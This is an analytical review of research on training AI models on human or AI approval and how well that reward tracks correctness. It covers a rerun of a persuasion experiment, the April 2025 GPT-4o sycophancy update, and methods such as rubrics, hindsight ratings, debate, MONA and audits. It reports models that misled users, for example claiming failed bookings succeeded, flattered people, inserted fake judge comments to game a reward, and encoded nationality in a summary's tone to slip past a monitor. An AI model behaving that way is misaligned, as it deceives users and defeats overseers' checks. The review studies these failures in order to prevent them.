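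The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The training code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one setting, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the whole story. To fit it in, they replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

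Chandna and colleagues next reintroduced the faults that left text missing and kept the other changes. Accuracy remained close to guessing, but it no longer fell while the reward rose. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but in this run the text was missing and the pattern did not appear, so the new model or the new instructions must also have mattered. The comparison does show convincingly that the model needed the story to learn to answer correctly.

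The rerun shows that training on a reward from human votes can make a model much more accurate, but it had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Suppose the false approval rate had still risen from 47% to 70%. Before training, 51 answers in 100 would be wrong and people would approve 24 of them. After training, 28 would be wrong and people would approve 20. Users would see slightly fewer convincing mistakes, but each mistake would be harder to catch. Nobody has measured whether this happens.

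An earlier version, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, includes a reply by members of the original team. They say they designed the reward model's flaws to imitate supervisors without time to check a long document. They never told the model to deceive or rewarded it for deception as such. They also argue that software for this kind of training commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but grant that intention is a matter of degree.

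This reply is partly persuasive, because a rater who gets three minutes for a long passage is not much better placed than a reward model that never sees it. But the original paper presented its training as a standard pipeline, and nobody designing a product would deliberately hide the story from the model that has to answer questions about it. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, although the critics say the paper never mentions these features. However, the appendix also omits the story from the trained model's inputs, when the code actually supplied a shortened version, so readers couldn't have learned the actual setup from it.

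A narrower finding survives, which is that training can teach a model to persuade if the reward can't separate correct answers from wrong ones and the model has little chance of being right. Real people then catch fewer of its mistakes. The 24-point rise isn't a sound estimate of what happens in ordinary training. The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics wrote in the forum version that they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it. Its limitation is that the reward came from two easy tests rather than from anyone's approval.

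The control run also weakens the strongest form of the criticism. If it used the same shortened stories, the model could learn to answer correctly more often when rewarded for correctness, so the missing text made learning hard but not impossible.

### Training on users' own clicks

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They think this has already happened in commercial products, through feedback from users, who have a stake in the answer, rather than from paid raters.

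In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Carroll, Marcus Williams and other colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, played by another language model, in settings such as emotional support and help with bookings. The models learned to win good ratings by manipulating and deceiving users, for instance by telling a user that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

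Even when only 2% of users were easily won over, models learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating everyone else properly. This manipulation is hard to find by sampling. If 2 conversations in 100 are bad, someone who reads 100 at random has about a 13% chance of seeing none.

The researchers designed the simulated users to respond in particular ways, and the models were small by today's standards. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn during training to find users whose clicks reward manipulation, but it doesn't show how many real users would respond that way.

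### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. Users found that the updated model praised poor ideas and agreed too readily. According to the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged people towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The new reward from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was only one of several changes, each of which had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also had evidence that the chatbot's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The case fits the theory that approval from people with a stake in the answer rewards flattery, but outsiders can't tell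 how much of the flattery the clicks caused, because they haven't seen the model trained without them.

Before release, the model's results on automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But their approval was unlikely to reveal a fault in a reward based on users' approval. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy.

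Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly identified flattery as the problem. The company weighed this against the favourable numbers and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

Like Leibniz's painters, the testers whose warning OpenAI overruled felt that something was wrong without saying why. They had used earlier models for a long time, so they had a basis for comparison that a new user trying the model for an afternoon would lack. Michael Brady advises treating an emotion as a reason to look further. Had OpenAI done this, a few days spent asking what felt wrong might have revealed the flattery.

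This case doesn't show that testers' feelings are generally more reliable than users' clicks. People remember the testers' warning because it came true. To judge such warnings, we would need to know how often testers felt that something was off about a model that turned out to be fine, and OpenAI's accounts don't include that number. Both groups also relied on human impressions. Users reported whether they liked an answer, while testers judged whether the model behaved as it should.

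OpenAI said it would let behaviour problems, including unreliability and deception, block a release even when the measured results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy to the tests it uses to decide on a release, give hands-on testing more weight, and let some users try models in an early trial phase and comment on them.

### Whether flattery has fallen

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, reports a large fall in sycophancy. On a test in which lower scores mean less sycophancy, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard version 0.052 and its reasoning version 0.040. Preliminary measurements of real conversations suggested that sycophancy had become 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

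OpenAI reported these figures itself, and the way it reduced sycophancy makes them harder to interpret. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. If the later test used a similar scorer, part of the apparent improvement could be flattery that the scorer no longer detects, just as heavy training on predicted approval had produced summaries that people disliked. The figures from real conversations are somewhat better evidence because users supplied the prompts, but they still depend on a judgement about which replies were sycophantic.

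Independent tests have compared models with people. Cheng and colleagues, for example, found that models endorsed users' actions more often than people did. This is compatible with a developer's finding that its models have become less sycophantic, because a model could be much less sycophantic than GPT-4o was in April 2025 and still be more indulgent than a friend or a stranger on a forum. But a developer's test can't show how its model compares with people, and comparing models at a single point in time doesn't reveal a trend. To establish whether flattery is falling across the industry, outsiders would have to put the same questions to each new model and keep those questions from developers, since a published test can easily become a target for training.

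The fall between GPT-4o and GPT-5 shows that a developer can greatly reduce a fault, on its own measure, once it looks for the fault. It isn't evidence that approval became more accurate, because OpenAI added a separate signal to counter a known bias. That method works only for biases that someone has thought to measure.

### An experiment that would decide the question

No experiment so far has combined ordinary training, known right answers and human evaluators who had a realistic amount of time to judge. The summarization experiments and InstructGPT used ordinary training but mostly relied on human verdicts. Wen and colleagues had right answers and human evaluators, but their training was faulty. The corrected rerun had better training and right answers, but no human evaluators.

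A decisive experiment would use long documents and questions that specialists had settled without a time limit. Both the model and the raters would have the complete document. Paid raters would compare the model's answers, and the researchers would fit a reward model to those choices and train against it in the usual way, saving copies of the model at several levels of optimisation pressure. They would also train a second model, from the same starting point, on the specialists' answers. Any model that becomes more capable may also argue better, so only a difference between the two models would show what training on approval adds.

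New raters would then judge answers from the starting model and both trained ones, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Some raters would get three minutes and others half an hour or a day, because people who use a chatbot at work sometimes have that long. The raters should judge wrong answers that different models gave to the same questions. A better model fails mainly on hard questions, where people make more mistakes anyway, so comparing all the models' wrong answers would make training look more harmful than it was.

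The number of questions needed is a practical obstacle. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the false approval rate from 40% to 50%, the researchers would need verdicts on nearly 400 wrong answers from each model. If a trained model gets 72% of its answers right, as in the corrected rerun, getting that many wrong answers takes about 1,400 questions, and more if the models have to get the same questions wrong.

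If the false approval rate rose clearly more with optimisation pressure in the model trained on approval than in the model trained on the specialists' answers, then approval loses accuracy when a system trains to win it, even without faults in the set-up. If it rose equally in both, the cause would be greater skill at arguing, and replacing approval with a better reward wouldn't remove the problem. If it rose in neither, the developer could keep using raters' approval for questions of this kind, at least at the levels of pressure and reading times the experiment covered.

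## Ways to check or improve approval, and how well they work

If raters approve wrong answers because they can't see the errors, developers can try to change what raters see and when they judge, or they can train on something other than approval. The clearest successes so far are in mathematics and code, where developers need approval least because a program can check the answer.

### Reasons and rubrics

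A developer might ask raters to explain each choice and discard choices with poor explanations. But Wu's swapped responses showed that people often defend choices they never made, so a written reason may not be the real one. A rubric avoids this problem because training rewards the listed criteria directly. The criteria don't have to be anyone's real reasons, as long as responses that meet them are good.

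Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, working from a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A judging model decided whether a response met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share it met:

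$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is a criterion's weight, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A response that meets two essential criteria, misses an important one and avoids a pitfall scores $2.9/3.6 = 0.81$. In another version, which worked better overall, the judge read the rubric and gave a single mark out of ten.

The team tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In one comparison, a model trained on a judge's marks without a rubric scored 23.9%. Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%, and giving it a rubric based on that answer raised it to 35.9%. A rubric written without the reference answer gave 32.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having a good answer in advance, which developers often lack for personal advice.

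GPT-4o-mini both gave the training rewards and graded the main HealthBench test, so those gains could partly reflect answers that suited this judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared the same judge with a panel of three stronger models. At the start, the judge wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria for medical answers and 20% for scientific ones. The researchers then trained a model on its verdicts and examined the criteria that the judge newly counted as met at each stage. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits early in training and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

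A stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare medical answers from the model trained with the stronger judge and the model it started from. Panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

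This partly supports Leibniz's view of the painters, since an overall verdict caught faults that the list of criteria missed. The support is limited because the panel members were AI models, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule out errors that the panel shares with the judges. A developer could add criteria against padding and false claims, but listing every way an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing what it should mention.

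### Verdicts after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed collecting ratings after the outcome is known. A shopper told by a chatbot that a television has 8K resolution may rate the chatbot highly, then change their mind when the television arrives. Waiting for real purchases would be slow and could harm people, so the researchers had a language model simulate what the shopper would do and what would happen next. The evaluator then rated the chatbot after seeing the simulated result.

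The method addresses a problem with ratings given at the end of a conversation, which depend on what the rater expects to happen. The chatbot can raise those expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution. According to Liang and colleagues, even an imperfect simulation helps as long as its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer.

In one set of experiments, a chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. Another language model played the customer and gave the ratings. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but led to worse purchases, because the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. Training on ratings given after the simulated outcome improved both satisfaction and purchases.

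The team then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots. Utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
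| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. A developer who compared the chatbots by immediate approval would have found no reason to prefer the honest one.

But hindsight is easy to use in a simulated shop, because the simulation can look up each product's features in a table. No such table exists for a change of career. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that advice with complicated, long-term consequences will need more than a simple simulation. People in the study who bought nothing also got no further information, so they couldn't have found out that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase. Waiting also doesn't help when the advice changes the person's standards. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies made people surer that they were in the right, and someone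 who loses a friend after such advice may still think it was good.

### Help for the rater

Another approach is to help the rater find mistakes. In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Supporters hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so that raters can pick the right answer to a question they couldn't answer alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate helps people correct their judgments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. By design, about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single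 AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is low for a choice between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which is too small to show clearly that 57.6% is better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, but the rise there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant. Another protocol weighted the votes of several people who judged the same debate, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

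Earlier results on debate were mixed. According to Carro and colleagues' review, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, because quotations from it gave the judge new evidence. Debate often added little when the judge could already see everything.

Other kinds of help can mislead raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested ways to assist people rating factual accuracy. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw its judgment and reasoning did worse than unaided raters. Raters who saw only search results or a debate did about as well as unaided raters whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly because they ignored the material.

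*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right. On those it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. This kind of help can therefore make raters more accurate on average without making them better at catching the model's mistakes.

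Help worked better in a task with definite requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers looked for defects in court claims that the defendant hadn't answered. With an AI assistant, they rejected more of the invalid claims and accepted valid ones about as often as before. They relied on the assistant too much at times but caught most of its mistakes, probably because they could check what it told them against the case documents.

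*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong model solved programming problems and logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model decided whether to accept it. Adding the critic lowered the share of wrong solutions accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

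Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the condition suggests an easy test to run before training. The test would measure whether the critic is more accurate than the rater on questions with known answers, and whether the rater checks the critic's claims. Someone with three minutes to review a long contract may be able to check one quoted clause, but not a claim about how courts usually read such clauses.

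### Programs and AI judges

For some tasks, a developer can replace the human rater with a program that checks answers, and reward the ones that pass. A confident tone doesn't affect the program's check, but the check can still reward the wrong thing. A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning, or pass a test by writing the expected output into its code.

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that used programs to check closed problems and rubrics for open questions. Combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that would have passed a check of the final answer.

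A program can check only part of what makes advice good. For the letter to a landlord, it could confirm that the cited law exists and that the deadline is right, but it couldn't determine whether threatening to sue is wise when the tenant wants to stay in the flat. A system trained only on the parts a program can check might fill its letters with accurate citations and still give bad advice.

Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style, with verifiable rewards improving performance where answers can be checked. But people give a single verdict on style and facts together, and for most advice no program can check the content separately. Approval's weakness on facts therefore matters more than it would if people were judging only style.

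An AI judge, by contrast, can score any kind of output. People often trust a judge because it agrees with human raters, but that agreement doesn't establish that the judge is accurate if the raters' own accuracy is unknown. Training a model on the judge's scores can also make those scores less accurate, as it can with human ratings.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison that rewarded the model for matching them.

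When the judge worked alone, its approval kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The model learned to insert fake comments from the judge into its solutions. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight votes on each solution, and the critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution. Accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and stayed there.

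| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| Known answers | 77.3% | Roughly level |

The steadiness matters more than the extra two points because, when no one knows the right answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

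The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Against a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to exploiting the judge unless developers restrict the players.

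In another version of the experiment, the judge compared two solutions at once, as human raters usually do in RLHF. The model learned to exploit these comparisons even faster than single verdicts, because the judge's preference often depended on something other than correctness. These results come from an AI judge assessing mathematics, and nobody has yet shown that debate training gives the same protection when the raters are human or the task is giving advice.

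### Approval of each step

All these methods assume that approval is weaker evidence than the outcome. Some researchers argue that approval can be the safer reward for powerful systems.

Paul Christiano, who co-led the 2017 backflip experiments, proposed a version of this idea in a post preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly his overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whichever action best achieves its goal, even if its overseer would be appalled.

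Hugh's rating is close to what Hume or Lewis meant by approval under good conditions, and it raises the same difficulty. The later Arbital post *Abstract approval-direction* notes that a formal version needs a definition of what the operator would think "upon reflection". In practice, Arthur has to use Hugh's hasty approval to predict what Hugh would approve of after careful thought.

Google DeepMind turned a related idea into a training method. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the way ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it. Their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", rewards a step only for its immediate result and for how promising an overseer thinks it is:

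$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \cdots\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_i^A$ is the overseer's approval of the step as a contribution to what comes later. David Lindner, one of the researchers, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that the immediate reward for an intermediate plan is often zero, because the plan hasn't achieved anything yet. In that case, the step's reward comes entirely from the overseer's approval.

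In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for the share of tests its code passed. Suppose demanding and trivial tests both earn 1 for correctness, but the code passes 60% of the demanding tests and all of the trivial ones. The total reward is then 1.6 for demanding tests and 2 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 1 either way, so the model gains nothing by writing tests that are easier to pass.

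Both models had the same sources of reward. The model with ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that it hadn't seen.

In a second experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to pass nationality on through the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The decisions of the model trained with MONA didn't depend on nationality.

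In both experiments, the overseer never had to notice the trick, which is central to the advocates' case. Training that rewards outcomes may produce a plan that nobody understands and that only appears to succeed. If each step earns a reward only when it makes sense to the overseer, training gives the system no reason to set up such a plan. Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this claim by showing that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step.

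MONA also stops the system from learning good plans that the overseer can't appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system that needed their approval probably wouldn't have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, for which they think more monitoring is enough. The method doesn't prevent faults that take only one step, such as sycophancy, because a flattering reply wins approval immediately.

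MONA also conflicts with using hindsight. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a loan summary on the decision a separate, fixed model made from it, the trained model went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. They therefore argue that approval should depend on whether a step looks good in advance, not on its results. Liang and colleagues instead recommend hindsight, because a chatbot can distort judgments people make in advance.

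Whether it is better to rely on outcomes or on an overseer's judgment beforehand seems to depend on what the system can influence. A shopping chatbot can affect what customers expect of a television but not what the television can do, so the outcome is better evidence. A system that writes its own tests can affect the results, so it may be safer to have an overseer read the tests first. An agent that both advises people and acts for them could distort either the overseer's judgment or the outcome.

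### Audits on a random sample

A developer can audit any reward to check whether it still tracks quality. At regular points in training, the developer randomly samples answers and collects the usual verdicts on them. Specialists who haven't seen those verdicts then determine which answers are wrong.

Researchers already run audits of roughly this kind, but with AI models in place of specialists. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel mark answers to 300 prompts after every 25 steps of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests whether leaving out randomly chosen criteria makes rubrics harder to exploit, compares the training judge with a stronger judge every 20 steps. Even if the stronger judge is always a little too generous, it can still reveal a problem, because a constant bias can't make its scores fall while the training judge's rise. But if the answers become persuasive enough to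 mislead both judges, both sets of scores will rise, so specialists who can look up the facts are a better check.

The size of the sample limits what an audit can find. Only wrong answers carry information about the false approval rate. If a share $w$ of answers is wrong, an audit of $N$ answers contains about $m = wN$ wrong ones, and an estimated false approval rate $f$ has a 95% margin of error of about

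$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

Even if raters approve none of the $m$ wrong answers, the true rate $f$ at which they approve wrong answers may be above zero. The highest $f$ that would produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-f)^m = 0.05$, so $f$ is roughly $3/m$. The table assumes that 20% of answers are wrong.

| Answers in each audit | Wrong answers | Margin around a rate of 40% | Rise from 40% that two audits have an 80% chance of detecting | Rate still possible if raters approve no wrong answers |
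|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | ±12 points | 25 points | 5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | ±7 points | 14 points | 1.5% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | ±3 points | 6 points | 0.3% |

With 300 answers, a developer would probably notice a rise as large as the 24 points that Wen and colleagues reported on reading questions, but would usually miss a rise half that size. Auditing becomes harder as systems improve because wrong answers become rarer. If only 5% of answers are wrong, specialists must check about 4,000 to find 200 wrong ones. At 20 minutes per answer, each audit would take them more than 1,300 hours.

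Averages also hide errors on rare topics. If one answer in a hundred concerns drug doses, a random sample of 1,000 contains about ten, of which perhaps two are wrong. The developer would have to sample such topics separately and more heavily. Some audit questions should be held back so that the model isn't optimized to pass the audit.

### Evidence for tasks that raters can't check

An experiment that compares a model trained on raters' approval with one trained on specialists' answers can also test a method for improving approval. It needs a third model, which the raters train with the method's help on questions they can't settle alone. Researchers call this design sandwiching. The share of the gap that the method closes is

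$$G = \frac{\text{accuracy with the method} - \text{accuracy with unaided approval}}{\text{accuracy with specialists' answers} - \text{accuracy with unaided approval}}$$

Kenton and colleagues used an AI judge instead of the raters and known answers instead of specialists. In their experiment, debate closed about 45% of the gap.

One such figure wouldn't be enough, because developers want to use the method on questions that even specialists can't settle. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment with raters who know less and less relative to the specialists, and with more and more training. If $G$ stayed near 45% and the false approval rate didn't rise, there would be some reason to expect the method to keep working slightly beyond the conditions tested. If $G$ fell towards zero as the raters' disadvantage grew, the method would help only with questions that raters could almost answer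 without it.

For personal advice, researchers could measure results instead of collecting verdicts. They could randomly assign tenants in deposit disputes to either a model trained with the method or one trained on ordinary approval, and count how many get their money back. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55%, they would need nearly 1,600 tenants for each model and would have to wait until the disputes were over.
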